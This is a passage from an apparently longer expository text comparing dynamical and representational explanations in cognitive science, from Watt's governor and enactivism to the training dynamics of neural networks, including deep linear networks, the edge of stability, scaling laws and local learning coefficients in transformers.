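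Van Gelder contrasted this device with an imaginary computational governor, which an engineer might design by dividing the job into steps:

1. Measure the flywheel's speed.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they match, return to step 1. Otherwise, measure the steam pressure, calculate how much it should change, and calculate the valve adjustment that this requires.
4. Adjust the valve and return to step 1.

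This machine would need an internal symbol for each quantity and rules for combining them. Watt's governor has neither. Its arms obey

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

where θ is the angle between the arms and the vertical, dθ/dt is how fast that angle is changing, and d²θ/dt² is its acceleration. The engine's speed is ω, and n is the gearing between engine and spindle, so nω is the speed of the spindle. The first term on the right is the outward push from the spinning. The second is the pull of gravity, where g is gravitational acceleration and l is the length of the arms. The third is friction at the hinges, whose strength is r. Without friction, the arms would swing back and forth forever instead of settling.

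Suppose the arms are half a metre long and the spindle turns about once a second. The outward push balances gravity when cos θ = g/(l(nω)²), which gives an angle of 60°. The arms would settle near 66° if the spindle turned 10% faster, and near 52° if it turned 10% slower.

But the speed does not stay constant while the arms move, because the arms control the valve. Van Gelder left the engine's own equation unspecified. A simple textbook version is

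J dω/dt = k cos θ − F

where J is the flywheel's inertia, k is the strength of the steam and F is the load. Higher arms mean a smaller cos θ and therefore less driving force. Since ω appears in the equation for θ, and θ in the equation for ω, each variable continuously affects how the other changes. Dynamicists call this relation coupling.

We can also use the two equations to calculate the speed at which the engine will settle. If the load increases by 10%, cos θ has to rise from 0.50 to 0.55, so the arms drop to about 57° and the engine runs about 5% slower. A computational governor could fully restore the desired speed, because it stores that speed and compares it with the actual one. No part of Watt's governor stores a desired speed. The length of the arms, the gearing, the steam and the load determine the speed at which the engine settles.

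Van Gelder argued that the governor performs a task that seems to require measurement and calculation without doing either, so perhaps brains do without them too. He did not claim that the governor thinks. The example shows only that such brains are possible, and it counts only against symbols. Van Gelder needed a further argument to show that the governor has no representations.

### Does the arm angle represent the engine's speed?

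Van Gelder argued, for four reasons, that it is misleading to say that the angle of the governor's arms represents the speed of the engine, though most people who see how the governor works will want to say so. William Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, rejects all four reasons but accepts van Gelder's definition of a representation as a state that stands in for something and so enables the system to behave appropriately towards it.

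One of van Gelder's reasons was that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replies that the word does not matter. Anyone who explains the device has to point out that the arms rise as the flywheel speeds up and that the valve responds to the arms. Watt needed the arms because the flywheel's speed cannot move the valve directly, whereas the angle of the arms can.

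Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between angle and speed would not by itself make one represent the other. Bechtel agrees, and adds that a representation needs a user, here the valve. The same requirement applies to animals. Certain cells in a frog's retina fire when small shapes move across its field of view, and biologists call them bug detectors because the frog responds by trying to catch a bug.

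Next, van Gelder denied that the arm angle even correlates properly with the engine's speed, because the arms lag whenever the speed changes. When our engine first runs 10% too fast, the arms may still be at 60°. Bechtel answered that a representation can be late or wrong. A thermometer just brought in from the cold still represents the temperature of the room, even though its reading is wrong for a few minutes.

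Van Gelder's deepest reason for denying that the governor's arms represent the engine's speed was that the arms and the engine are coupled, meaning that each constantly changes the other. He thought this relation was too subtle for the concept of representation to capture. A map of Toronto, by contrast, does not change Toronto. Bechtel sees no reason why a state cannot stand in for something that it also affects. Similarly, a speedometer reading shows a car's speed and also changes it when the driver brakes in response.

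Bechtel has the stronger argument here. If someone holds the governor's arms up by hand, the valve closes and the engine slows down, even if the engine was not running fast. Flipping a disc in Othello-GPT's internal board state had the same kind of effect. The arm angle seems to meet all four of Yetman's conditions for a representation.

This conclusion is modest, however, because Bechtel admits that this notion of representation makes representations "fairly ubiquitous". They occur even in the chemistry of fermentation, where the presence of the molecule ADP carries the information that the cell needs more energy. Tonneau suggests that van Gelder and Bechtel probably disagree because they have different conceptions of representation. The arm angle is also unlike a symbol, because it varies continuously and no rule combines it with other tokens.

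Bechtel suspects that dynamicists mainly object to sentence-like representations. Van Gelder and the linguist Robert Port did allow that the states and trajectories of a dynamical system can represent things. They insisted only that the rules by which the system changes apply to numbers, not to whatever those numbers represent. This is true of neural networks, and someone who believes that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents Texas can accept it.

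### Tasks that seem to demand representations

The governor is always in contact with the engine it controls. Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing?*, objected that dynamicists had chosen examples in which this contact makes internal representations easy to do without. They called other tasks "representation-hungry". Some involve things that are absent, non-existent or merely possible, as when we plan next summer's holiday or wonder how life would have gone in another job. Others involve things that share no simple physical property, as when a burglar looking for valuables has to treat a ring, a stamp and a painting alike.

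If our behaviour depends on something that is not acting on our senses, something inside us presumably has to vary in its place. When the model was asked about the legs of the animal that spins webs, its state for "spider" played this role.

Stepp, Chemero and Turvey (2011), in *Philosophy for the Rest of Cognitive Science*, offer a dynamical account of one apparently representation-hungry ability. Many organisms keep up a daily rhythm for a while in constant darkness and prepare for dawn before it comes. Bechtel took this as evidence of an internal clock that represents the time of day. Stepp and colleagues use a pair of equations instead:

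dx/dt = f(x)
dy/dt = g(y) + k(x − y_τ)

Here x is the cycle of light and dark, y is the state of the organism, and f and g describe how each would change by itself. The coupling has strength k, and y_τ is the organism's state a short time τ ago. The last term pushes the organism towards a rhythm in which its state τ ago matches the cycle now. Its state now then matches the cycle τ from now, so the organism runs ahead of the cycle that drives it without calculating what will happen next.

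When Stepp and colleagues switched off the light cycle in simulations, the rhythm faded abruptly or gradually, depending on k. Real rhythms in plants, bacteria and birds also often fade in the dark. Stepp and colleagues consider this a problem for anyone who believes in an internal representation of time, but it is a minor one, since clocks run down and memories fade. Bechtel could also say that y represents the coming phase of the cycle, for the same reasons that the arm angle represents speed. The model does show that a system can anticipate an event without a separate step of prediction.

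A daily cycle is also an easy kind of absence to explain, because the cycle has driven the organism many times before. Planning a holiday in a country one has never visited is much harder to explain in this way. In *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, Facchin (2026) describes the challenge as the claim that it would be premature to give up representations altogether while nobody can explain such tasks without them. Dynamicists could accept this claim and keep looking for explanations that don't use representations. Facchin accepts that earlier replies have failed to convince people who believe in representations, and looks for a way to defuse the challenge rather than meet it.

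### When does an equation explain something?

Dynamicists' favourite experimental example is wagging both index fingers at the same pace. People can easily do this in phase, using the same muscles in both hands at the same moment, or in antiphase, using them alternately. If they start in antiphase and gradually speed up, their fingers suddenly switch to moving in phase, but the opposite switch does not happen.

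In 1985, Haken, Kelso and Bunz described this with a single variable, the relative phase φ, which measures how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. It is 0 when the fingers move in phase and π, about 3.14, when they move in antiphase. It changes according to

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

where the ratio b/a falls as the fingers speed up. Suppose a small slip brings φ down to 3.0. With a = 1 and b = 1, which corresponds to slow movement, dφ/dt is about 0.42, so φ rises back towards antiphase. With b = 0.1, for fast movement, it is about −0.09, so φ drifts further away until the fingers move in phase. Antiphase stops being stable when b/a falls below 0.25.

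Kaplan and Craver (2011) argue in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* that fitting the behaviour in this way is not enough to explain it. The model must also map plausibly onto the mechanism behind the phenomenon, with its variables corresponding to the mechanism's components, their activities or their organisation, and the mathematical relations between the variables corresponding to causal relations. Otherwise the model only redescribes what happens, just as a falling barometer helps us predict a storm without explaining it.

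The finger equation does badly by this standard. Relative phase measures the behaviour that needs explaining, not a part of the brain or the muscles, so the equation looks like a phenomenological law in the physicist's sense. The equations for the Watt governor do much better, because θ and ω belong to identifiable parts and each term corresponds to a force or a load. Van Gelder's own example is therefore a good mechanistic explanation. Bechtel makes a similar point by dividing the device into flywheel, arms and valve, which each work on a different physical principle.

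Dynamicists answer with an older account of explanation, associated with the philosopher Carl Hempel, in which we explain an event by deriving it from a general law and the circumstances. Stepp and colleagues argue that dynamical equations resemble such covering laws. The equations let us predict what will happen in untested conditions, and slightly altered versions of one equation can unify phenomena that seem unrelated. For example, in 1990 Schmidt, Carello and Turvey asked pairs of people to swing one leg each while watching each other, and found the same kind of switch. No nerve connects two people, so wiring inside a single body cannot be the whole explanation.

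The finger equation is also more useful than the barometer, because asking people to move faster makes their fingers switch, whereas moving a barometer's needle by hand will not cause a storm. But the equation does not specify which change in the nervous system would have the same effect.

Philosophers disagree about how much this omission matters. Gervais argues that prediction, unification and claims about what would happen in untried conditions are not enough to make a model explanatory, and considers whether it must also provide understanding. Meyer (2020), in *The Non-mechanistic Option*, defends dynamical explanations against the objections that they leave out causes, that their laws are not genuine laws, and that treating them as explanations confuses prediction with explanation.

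Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, presents a case that is harder for Kaplan and Craver to handle. Neurons with different molecular machinery can start firing in the same way, and mathematicians can reduce the detailed equations for all of them to one simple model. To explain why these cells behave alike, we need to know which details make no difference, and adding those details back to the model would not improve the explanation. The mechanism requirement therefore seems too strict for questions about what many mechanisms have in common, although it remains reasonable for questions about how one particular system works.

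Calling a model dynamical describes its mathematics, but philosophers disagree about what kind of explanation dynamical models give. Babies who have repeatedly found a toy in one place often keep reaching there after watching someone hide it in another. In a well-known dynamical model, this error arises because traces of earlier reaches combine with what the baby has just seen. Joel Walmsley (2008), in *Explanation in dynamical cognitive science*, counts the model as a covering-law explanation. Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, argues instead that work of this kind describes a mechanism, though a more complex and distributed one than philosophers usually consider.

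Bechtel thinks researchers need both kinds of explanation. A good equation for behaviour keeps them from looking for a mechanism behind something that never happens, and the mechanism shows how the system produces the behaviour that the equation describes. Daily rhythms illustrate this. In fruit flies, the gene *per* produces a protein that later blocks the gene's activity. The protein's level lags about eight hours behind that of the RNA from which the cell makes it. Stepp and colleagues mention this delay as an example of the kind their model uses. If τ corresponds to a delay in making proteins, their supposedly non-mechanistic model begins to satisfy Kaplan and Craver's requirement.

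### Smolensky's middle position

Paul Smolensky had already combined dynamics with representations in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988). Smolensky accepted that people sometimes follow explicit rules, as a beginner does with a recipe, but held that most skilled and intuitive thinking comes from a neural network whose activations change according to numerical equations. Those equations describe the network exactly, while rules about concepts describe it only approximately, much as Newton's mechanics approximates quantum mechanics.

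Concepts in such a network are patterns across many nodes, and they can vary with context. In Smolensky's example, subtracting a network's representation of an empty cup from its representation of a cup with coffee leaves something like a brown liquid touching porcelain. Doing the same with a can of coffee would leave a different pattern. The two patterns are similar enough for us to call both "coffee", but they are not copies of one token, as they would be in a symbolic system.

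Smolensky's main illustration was a network that answered questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the current when a resistance increases. The network contained many soft constraints but no statement of Ohm's law. Each constraint favoured certain combinations of answers, but others could override it. Given a consistent problem and unlimited time, the network gave the answers that Ohm's law requires. When the problem was inconsistent or time was short, it still settled on an answer that satisfied many of the constraints. A program that applied Ohm's law as a strict rule would have no sensible answer to an inconsistent problem.

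This gives Smolensky a reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn, who allowed that a network might implement a symbolic system. Symbolic rules describe a network's steps exactly if the network implements them. If the rules only approximate its behaviour, the network should fail systematically in ways that its equations predict but the rules do not. Language models seem to fail in this way when the content of a syllogism overrides its logical form. This evidence is not conclusive, because a symbolic system that had to compete with other mechanisms could fail in the same way.

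Smolensky also shows that an explanation can combine equations like van Gelder's with internal representations. Bechtel describes a later example by the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman, who trained a network with recurrent connections to predict the next word of a sentence. After "boys who Mary chases", it correctly predicted a plural verb, although the nearest noun was singular. The network had 70 hidden nodes, too many to interpret one by one, so Elman used a statistical method to find the few directions in which their activity varied most. Some of these directions distinguished sentences with singular subjects from sentences with plural ones. Elman was studying how the network's state changed, but his explanation also depended on what information that state carried.

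### Enactivism and neurophenomenology

None of these arguments draws on lived experience. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch did most to bring phenomenology and dynamics together. Their book *The Embodied Mind* (1991) draws on Merleau-Ponty and Buddhist meditation to develop enactivism, the view that an organism's history of acting and sensing determines which differences in its surroundings matter to it. Enactivism rejects the idea that an organism uses representations to recover a world already defined independently of it.

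Their simplest model was Bittorio, a ring of cells that are each either 0 or 1 and that all change together by a fixed rule. Its random environment sometimes alters one of the cells. Under one rule, a single disturbance moves the ring from one repeating pattern to another, and a second disturbance in the same place moves it back. Bittorio therefore ends up in a different pattern only after an odd number of such disturbances. Nobody designed the ring to respond differently to odd and even numbers, and it does so only because of how its cells interact.

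Bittorio is a good example of how a distinction can arise without a designer, but it is weaker evidence against representations. Its pattern carries information about whether the number of disturbances was odd, and it doesn't count as a representation mainly because Bittorio does nothing with that information. An animal that relied on the same distinction to find food would use the information, so this reason would not apply to it.

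Later "radical" enactivists want to displace representations altogether. In *Please Explain*, Lachlan Walmsley (2017) holds that they must then explain cognition another way, and finds two such explanations in their work, one based on dynamics and the other on the organism's history. The dispute over mechanisms extends to enactive cognitive science, where Meyer (2021) argues that attempts to introduce mechanistic explanation have failed.

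In 1996, Varela proposed neurophenomenology, a method in which researchers would train people to describe their experience carefully, use the descriptions to find patterns in brain recordings, and use each kind of evidence to refine the other. In 2002, Antoine Lutz, Varela and colleagues published an experiment in which volunteers looked at a field of dots until a three-dimensional shape appeared. After each trial, the volunteers reported how ready they had felt just before it, for instance steadily attentive or distracted. The researchers grouped the trials by these reports and found different patterns of synchronised electrical activity for different kinds of readiness, some of them before the shape appeared. If they had averaged all the trials, they would have treated these differences as noise.

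The French mathematician and philosopher Jean Petitot approached the same connection through geometry. Husserl had observed that a colour always appears spread over some area, and that a shape stands out where its colour changes abruptly. Petitot expressed this with a function s that assigns a quality s(x) to each point x in the visual field. Where s changes smoothly, neighbouring points merge into one region, and where it jumps, a boundary appears. In a row of brightness values 2, 2, 3, 8, 9, 9, the boundary falls between 3 and 8. Petitot linked this description to algorithms that divide images into regions and to the organisation of the visual cortex. He also held that newer mathematics, including dynamical systems theory, could capture the vague shapes of experience, such as "notched" or "lens-shaped", which Husserl had thought exact mathematics could not describe.

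This work turns descriptions of experience into testable claims, which Beckmann and colleagues' talk of grip and sediment does not do by itself. But it assumes that people can report their experience accurately, and that the structure they report matches a structure in the brain's activity. The match need not be close, since a film looks continuous but consists of separate frames. The smooth flow of experience therefore does not show that the process behind it is smooth. A match also would not rule out representations. Petitot's function assigns a colour to every place in view, and a neuroscientist could reasonably call a brain state with that structure a representation of the scene.

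Neurophenomenology is even harder to apply to artificial networks, because its method begins with reports of experience. A language model can easily produce a paragraph about feeling ready or distracted, since it has trained on many such paragraphs written by people. Researchers would need evidence that this text describes any experience before they could use it the way Lutz and Varela used their volunteers' reports.

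## Explaining a network by how it changes in training

We can record a network's training completely, unlike a person's experience, by saving every weight after every update. We also know the rule that produced each change. For very simple networks, we can solve the equations that describe training by hand and calculate in advance what the network will learn and when.

### A network with two weights

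The network f(x) = w₂w₁x has one input, one hidden node and no non-linear function, so it only multiplies its input by u = w₁w₂. Suppose the right answer is always sx, where s is a fixed slope such as 3. If the average of x² over the training examples is 1, the loss is L = ½(s − w₁w₂)².

Gradient descent changes the weights in separate steps. Gradient flow is an idealised version in which the steps are infinitely small, so that the weights change smoothly:

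dw₁/dt = w₂(s − w₁w₂)
dw₂/dt = w₁(s − w₁w₂)

Time here is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, one unit of time is 100 updates. The two weights are coupled, like the arms and the engine in Watt's governor, because each affects how the other changes. If both weights are close to zero, both change slowly, even when the error is large.

The square of w₁ changes at the rate 2w₁ · dw₁/dt, which is 2w₁w₂(s − w₁w₂). The square of w₂ changes at the same rate, so the difference w₁² − w₂² keeps its starting value throughout training.

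We can use this law to estimate roughly where the one-node network from the beginning had to end up. Its weights started at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1, and any two positive weights with a product of 1.5 would have solved its task. Under gradient flow, w₂² − w₁² would have stayed at 0.75, and the only positive weights that also have a product of 1.5 are about 1.08 and 1.39. Because the network's steps were not infinitely small, w₂² − w₁² fell to 0.63 after the first update and 0.61 after the second, and the weights reached 1.10 and 1.35 instead.

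If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, and both squares are the same as u. The product then changes at the rate

du/dt = w₂ · dw₁/dt + w₁ · dw₂/dt = (w₁² + w₂²)(s − u) = 2u(s − u)

To solve this, we move everything that contains u to one side, which gives du/[u(s − u)] = 2dt. Integrating both sides gives ln[u/(s − u)] = 2st + constant. If u starts at u₀, then

u(t) = s / [1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st)]

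This curve is S-shaped and reaches half of s at t = ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s). With u₀ = 0.01, this time is about 0.95 for a slope of 3 and 2.30 for a slope of 1.

| Time | Share of target reached, s = 3 | Share of target reached, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 6% |
| 1.50 | 96% | 17% |
| 2.30 | 100% | 50% |
| 3.50 | 100% | 92% |

The same equation holds throughout training, even though someone watching the loss might think that the network learns nothing for a while and then suddenly understands. The equation predicts the network's output for every input at every moment, and leaves out only what x stands for.

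### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network has several layers of weights but no non-linear functions. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed that training such a network can be equivalent to training many copies of the two-weight network side by side.

Suppose a network has one input node for canaries, another for salmon, and six output nodes for properties. Both animals breathe, eat, move and grow, but only the canary flies and only the salmon swims. Singular value decomposition splits the table of correct answers into independent patterns, or modes, and gives each one a strength. Here the mode for what the animals have in common has strength 3, and the mode for what distinguishes them has strength 1.

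Saxe and colleagues proved that if the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights are suitably aligned, each mode follows the two-weight equations without affecting the others, with the mode's strength in place of s. The table above therefore also shows how quickly the network learns about canaries and salmon. At time 1.5, the network has learned 96% of what they have in common but only 17% of what distinguishes them. Its output for a canary is 0.57 for flying and 0.40 for swimming, where the right values are 1 and 0. The value for swimming rises from almost zero to 0.40 and then falls back, although no training example showed a canary swimming.

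With only one hidden node, the network could learn only the stronger mode, so it would give both animals 0.5 for flying and 0.5 for swimming. *Neural networks* (2023), a review of the field, reports that deep linear networks reproduce several features of how infants learn concepts, at least qualitatively. These include the gradual division of broad categories into narrower ones, and temporary mistakes known as semantic illusions.

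Saxe and colleagues tested their formula on 32 made-up items with 1,000 features each, generated from a branching family tree. The formula was a good approximation even when the weights started at small random values, and a reasonable one for a network with non-linear nodes. They warned that the match with non-linear networks probably depends on the task. Simon and colleagues report a similar pattern more widely, in that non-linear networks often learn simpler functions before more complex ones.

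So an explanation by training can predict a particular wrong answer, such as the swimming canary, and when it will disappear, because we know every mode in the data. Nobody can list the modes in the text that language models train on. The 160-million-weight Pythia model ranked "Paris" first and later third. This rise and fall looked a little like that of the canary error, but we would have to find the competing patterns before we could explain it the same way.

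### Why some quantities stay constant

If we double w₁ and halve w₂, the two-weight network still computes the same function. Physicists call a change that makes no difference a symmetry, and Emmy Noether's theorem connects symmetries with quantities that stay constant. For example, energy stays constant because the laws of physics are the same today as yesterday. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) proves a similar result for neural networks under gradient flow. Since the result depends on the network's architecture and not on its data, it also covers non-linear networks.

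| Change that leaves the outputs the same | Where it is possible | What gradient flow keeps constant |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply a node's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number | Nodes that compute max(0, z) | The sum of the squared incoming weights minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights |
| Multiply a group of weights by a positive number | Weights just before a layer that rescales activations to a standard size | The sum of the squared weights |
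| Add the same number to every score | The final step that turns scores into probabilities | The sum of the weights that shift those scores |

The second row is the easiest to understand. If scaling a weight vector up or down does not change the loss, the loss has no slope along the vector. Gradient flow then moves the weights at right angles to the vector, which changes its direction but not its length.

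*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) points out that earlier frameworks could derive a constant quantity only from symmetries that meet a further condition.

These laws predict which of many equivalent solutions a network will reach, as they did for the one-node network. They cannot by themselves explain a particular answer, because equivalent solutions give the same answers. For example, weights of 1 and 3 compute the same function as weights of 2 and 1.5, although w₁² − w₂² is −8 for the first pair and 1.75 for the second. Similarly, two language models could differ in every one of these quantities and still give the same reply to every prompt.

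### The stability limit

Real training takes steps of a definite size, and steps that are too large make it fail. We can see why from the loss L = ½Sx², where x is a weight's distance from its best value and S is the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes. The slope is Sx, so one update with learning rate η gives

x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x

Each update multiplies the distance by 1 − ηS. The distance shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1, which for a positive curvature requires S to be less than 2/η. If S is greater than 2/η, every update overshoots the best value and lands further away on the other side. For example, with a curvature of 20, a learning rate of 0.09 multiplies the distance by −0.8 each time, so the weight converges to the best value. A learning rate of 0.11 multiplies it by −1.2, so the weight diverges.

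The loss of a network with many weights has a different curvature in each direction. Sharpness is the largest of these curvatures, since the most curved direction is the first to become unstable. In the two-weight network, the sharpness at any solution is w₁² + w₂². For a slope of 3 and equal weights, the sharpness is 6, so a learning rate above about 0.33 would make the solution unstable.

### The edge of stability

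In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that a real network can keep training after the sharpness exceeds 2/η, although training would fail above that limit if the loss were exactly quadratic. The loss of a real network is nearly quadratic only close to any given point. The team computed each update from the whole training set, and while the sharpness was below 2/η, it tended to keep rising. Once it crossed the limit, the weights began to bounce back and forth in the steepest direction and the loss jumped, but training recovered. From then on, the sharpness stayed at or just above 2/η, while the loss rose and fell from step to step but declined in the long run. The team called this regime the edge of stability.

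In one experiment, lowering the learning rate midway through training raised the limit from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately started to climb again and levelled off at the new limit. This is good evidence that the sharpness had stopped rising because of the old limit, and not because there were no sharper regions left for the network to reach.

Tiny steps avoid the limit but make training very slow. When Cohen and colleagues approximated gradient flow for a standard image classifier, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the limit throughout would require a learning rate below 0.0009. They did not know why sharpness rises. Simon and colleagues note that there is now a proof for deep linear networks, but still no quantitative explanation for realistic ones.

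Researchers understand better why training recovers. Cohen returned to the problem with other colleagues, in a paper presented in 2025. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, give up on predicting each bounce and describe the average path instead. Suppose the weights are a distance x from this path, in the steepest direction q. The slope of the loss at that point is approximately

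∇L + xSq + ½x²∇S

where ∇L and ∇S are the slopes of the loss and of the sharpness on the average path. The second term pushes the weights back across the path, which causes the bouncing. Because x is positive about as often as it is negative, this term averages out to zero. But x² is never negative, so the third term does not average out. It pushes the weights steadily towards lower sharpness. If we now count time in updates, the average path follows

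dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S]

where σ² is the average of x². The equation has no number to adjust by hand, because only one value of σ² keeps the sharpness at exactly 2/η. Following the loss alone would make the sharpness rise, so the bounces grow until their downward push cancels the rise.

The team tested a more general version of this equation on a transformer that classifies images. The network's sharpness reached the limit around step 2,900, and a second direction reached it around step 3,600. The predicted path stayed close to the real one, while gradient flow drifted away. The equation also predicted the size of the bounces and the smoothed loss. It was less accurate with large learning rates and could go wrong after large spikes in the loss, especially with the type of loss that language models use. The derivation is informal, so the evidence for the equation comes mainly from these tests.

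The experiments also differ from ordinary training, in which each update uses only a small random batch of examples. In ordinary training, the sharpness does not settle at 2/η, but *Edge of Stochastic Stability* reports that a related quantity, "batch sharpness", does.

The bouncing also breaks the conservation laws. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, November 2026) applied the equation for the average path to the two-weight network with a slope s of 1. While the weights bounce, the difference between their squares, h = w₁² − w₂², shrinks. It stops shrinking when the bouncing stops, usually before the weights are equal. At a solution, the sharpness is √(h² + 4s²), which cannot stay above 2/η. With a learning rate η of 0.9, h must therefore end up between −0.97 and 0.97. All three runs, at slightly different learning rates,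 ended at the largest value the limit allowed.

Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis also derived a formula for networks whose nodes compute max(0, z), but it holds only while the bouncing does not switch any node on or off. In their longer runs, this condition failed within ten updates.

How much this explains about a single answer depends on which quantity we use. Sharpness is one macroscopic variable, and a network that labels a photograph "cat" can have the same sharpness as one that labels it "dog". The equation for the average path is much more informative. Cohen and colleagues used it to follow a network's output for one example, but they had to track every weight in the network. The output jumped about during real training but changed steadily along the average path. The equation describes how the output reached its final value, but it does not identify anything in the photograph or the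 network that was responsible for that value.

### Scaling laws

We can derive the value 2/η from the rule for updating the weights. Scaling laws are less well understood and are still mostly phenomenological laws in the physicist's sense.

Suppose a language model's loss is 4.0 after training on a billion tokens, and a second model of the same design reaches 3.2 after ten billion. If the loss follows a power law, L = CD^(−α), where D is the amount of data and C and α are constants, another tenfold increase in data should cut the loss by a fifth again, to 2.56. We can predict this without knowing how either model works, although Simon and colleagues note that such laws hold among models with similar architectures.

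The modes of a deep linear network offer one possible explanation of why loss falls smoothly as a power law. Suppose the patterns in the data have strengths 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. Learning a pattern of strength s takes time roughly proportional to 1/s, ignoring a slowly changing logarithm, so the number of patterns learned, K, grows in proportion to the training time T. Each unlearned pattern adds ½s² to the loss, and the sum of 1/k² over all patterns after the Kth is about 1/K. The loss therefore falls in proportion to 1/T, which is a power law. If the strengths fell more slowly, as 1/k^0.75, the exponent would be ⅔ instead of 1. The network learns each pattern in an S-shaped burst, but thousands of these bursts at different times add up to a smooth curve.

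This shows how a power law could come from the data, but not that real scaling laws do. Simon and colleagues list other possible causes, such as the number of dimensions along which the data vary and the way networks store more features than they have nodes. The architecture and training method may also affect the exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues' calculation for text has not yet settled where scaling laws come from in general.

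Even a perfect scaling law would predict only the average loss. Suppose we test two models on the same two tokens, one of which is "Paris". The first model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and the other token 0.022, while the second model does the reverse. Both have an average loss of about 2.25, but only the first is likely to output the correct capital of France.

### Counting the directions that matter

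Sharpness describes the direction in which the loss changes fastest. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, deals more with directions in which the loss hardly changes. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, which researchers call the local learning coefficient when they compute it near a particular solution.

The local learning coefficient λ describes how the volume of weights around a solution with loss within a small amount ε of the minimum shrinks as ε does. The volume shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The following table shows what a single weight w, with its best value at 0, contributes.

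| Loss | Weights with a loss below ε | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|
| w² | w between −ε^½ and ε^½ | ½ |
| 100w² | w between −0.1ε^½ and 0.1ε^½ | ½ |
| w⁴ | w between −ε^¼ and ε^¼ | ¼ |
| Does not depend on w | Every value of w | 0 |

The coefficient is roughly half the number of weights that matter. It does not measure curvature, because the second loss in the table is a hundred times as sharp as the first, but both weights count equally toward the coefficient. The two-weight network has a coefficient of ½ at any solution with a slope of 3, because only the product of its weights matters. If both weights mattered separately, the coefficient would be 1.

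The theory describes Bayesian learning, which does not follow a path through the weights. A Bayesian learner gives every possible setting of the weights a probability and revises these probabilities as data arrive. After n examples, most of the probability goes to the region with the lowest value of approximately

nL + λ ln n

where L is the region's average loss per example. Suppose region A has a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10, and region B has a loss of 0.48 and a coefficient of 30. After 5,000 examples, A scores about 2,585 and B about 2,656, so the learner prefers the simpler but less accurate region A. After 20,000 examples, the scores are about 10,099 and 9,897, and B wins. The switch comes at about 9,100 examples, and it can be abrupt.

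*Math for AI safety* (2026) stresses that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to gradient descent. Researchers therefore have to test by experiment whether networks trained by gradient descent also move from one region to another.

### Stages in the training of a transformer

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the main experiment, reported in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They trained a language model for 50,000 steps and estimated its local learning coefficient along the way. The model had two attention layers, no MLPs and about 3 million weights. To estimate the coefficient, they randomly nudged the weights around their current values and measured the average rise in loss, with a smaller rise giving a lower coefficient.

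They divided training wherever the coefficient briefly levelled off, which gave five stages, and only then checked what the model had learned in each one.

| Steps | What changed in the model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | It learned which token usually follows the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It started to use the position of tokens and learned common sequences of three or four |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads in the first layer learned to attend to the previous token |
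| 8,500–17,000 | Two heads in the second layer became induction heads, which continue repeated sequences |
| 17,000–50,000 | The researchers found no major change |

The circuit that completes "Michael Jordan" when "Michael" appears a second time formed in the third and fourth stages. During these stages, the model got better at predicting the later pieces of "Dursley" in the opening of a Harry Potter novel once the name had appeared. The circuit's two sets of attention heads had begun to work together in the second stage, before the change was visible in the model's output or in what the heads attended to.

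Hoogland and colleagues found the first four stages in all five of their training runs, which started from different random weights. They also trained a transformer with about 50,000 weights to infer a linear rule from examples in its prompt. They again found five stages with the local learning coefficient, but measures based on curvature, including sharpness, did not show three of the four boundaries between them.

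The link to the theory is weaker than the table may suggest. The coefficient is strictly defined only at a minimum of the loss, but the researchers estimated it throughout training, when the weights were usually not at a minimum. The exact stage boundaries also depend on how much they smoothed the curve. During the third stage the coefficient fell, which suggests that the model became simpler. The theory usually describes switches in the other direction, towards lower loss and a higher coefficient, although simplification also occurs in some cases of delayed generalisation, where a network handles new examples only long after it has memorised its training examples. The researchers have not shown that changes in the coefficient cause changes in what the model can do.

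We also cannot tell from a single coefficient for the whole model that the fourth stage is about repetition. The researchers knew what induction heads do from earlier work on circuits and used separate tests to find them. Later studies therefore looked at smaller parts of the same kind of network. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) estimates a separate coefficient for each attention head. The coefficients follow similar curves early in training and then diverge. By the end, heads with a low coefficient follow simple procedures, such as induction or matching brackets, while heads with a high coefficient have memorised many short sequences.

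Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, came even closer to explaining individual answers. For a given token in a given text, they nudged the weights of one attention head at random and measured whether changes that made the model worse overall also made that token less likely. If so, the head probably helps to predict the token. Repeating this for all 16 heads gave each token a list of 16 numbers, which the researchers used to place it on a map. Tokens that continue a repeated sequence gradually moved away from the rest as the induction circuit formed. Spaces and line breaks formed a separate group, the "spacing fin", which nobody had noticed in this model before. The map had much the same structure in all four training runs.

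We can use this method to ask which heads matter for the "ley" in "Dursley" and when in training they began to matter. But the 16 numbers do not show what the heads compute. They also do not show that the tokens in the fin are spaces, which Wang and colleagues could see because they had coloured every point on the map by token type.

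## Explaining a network by its path during inference

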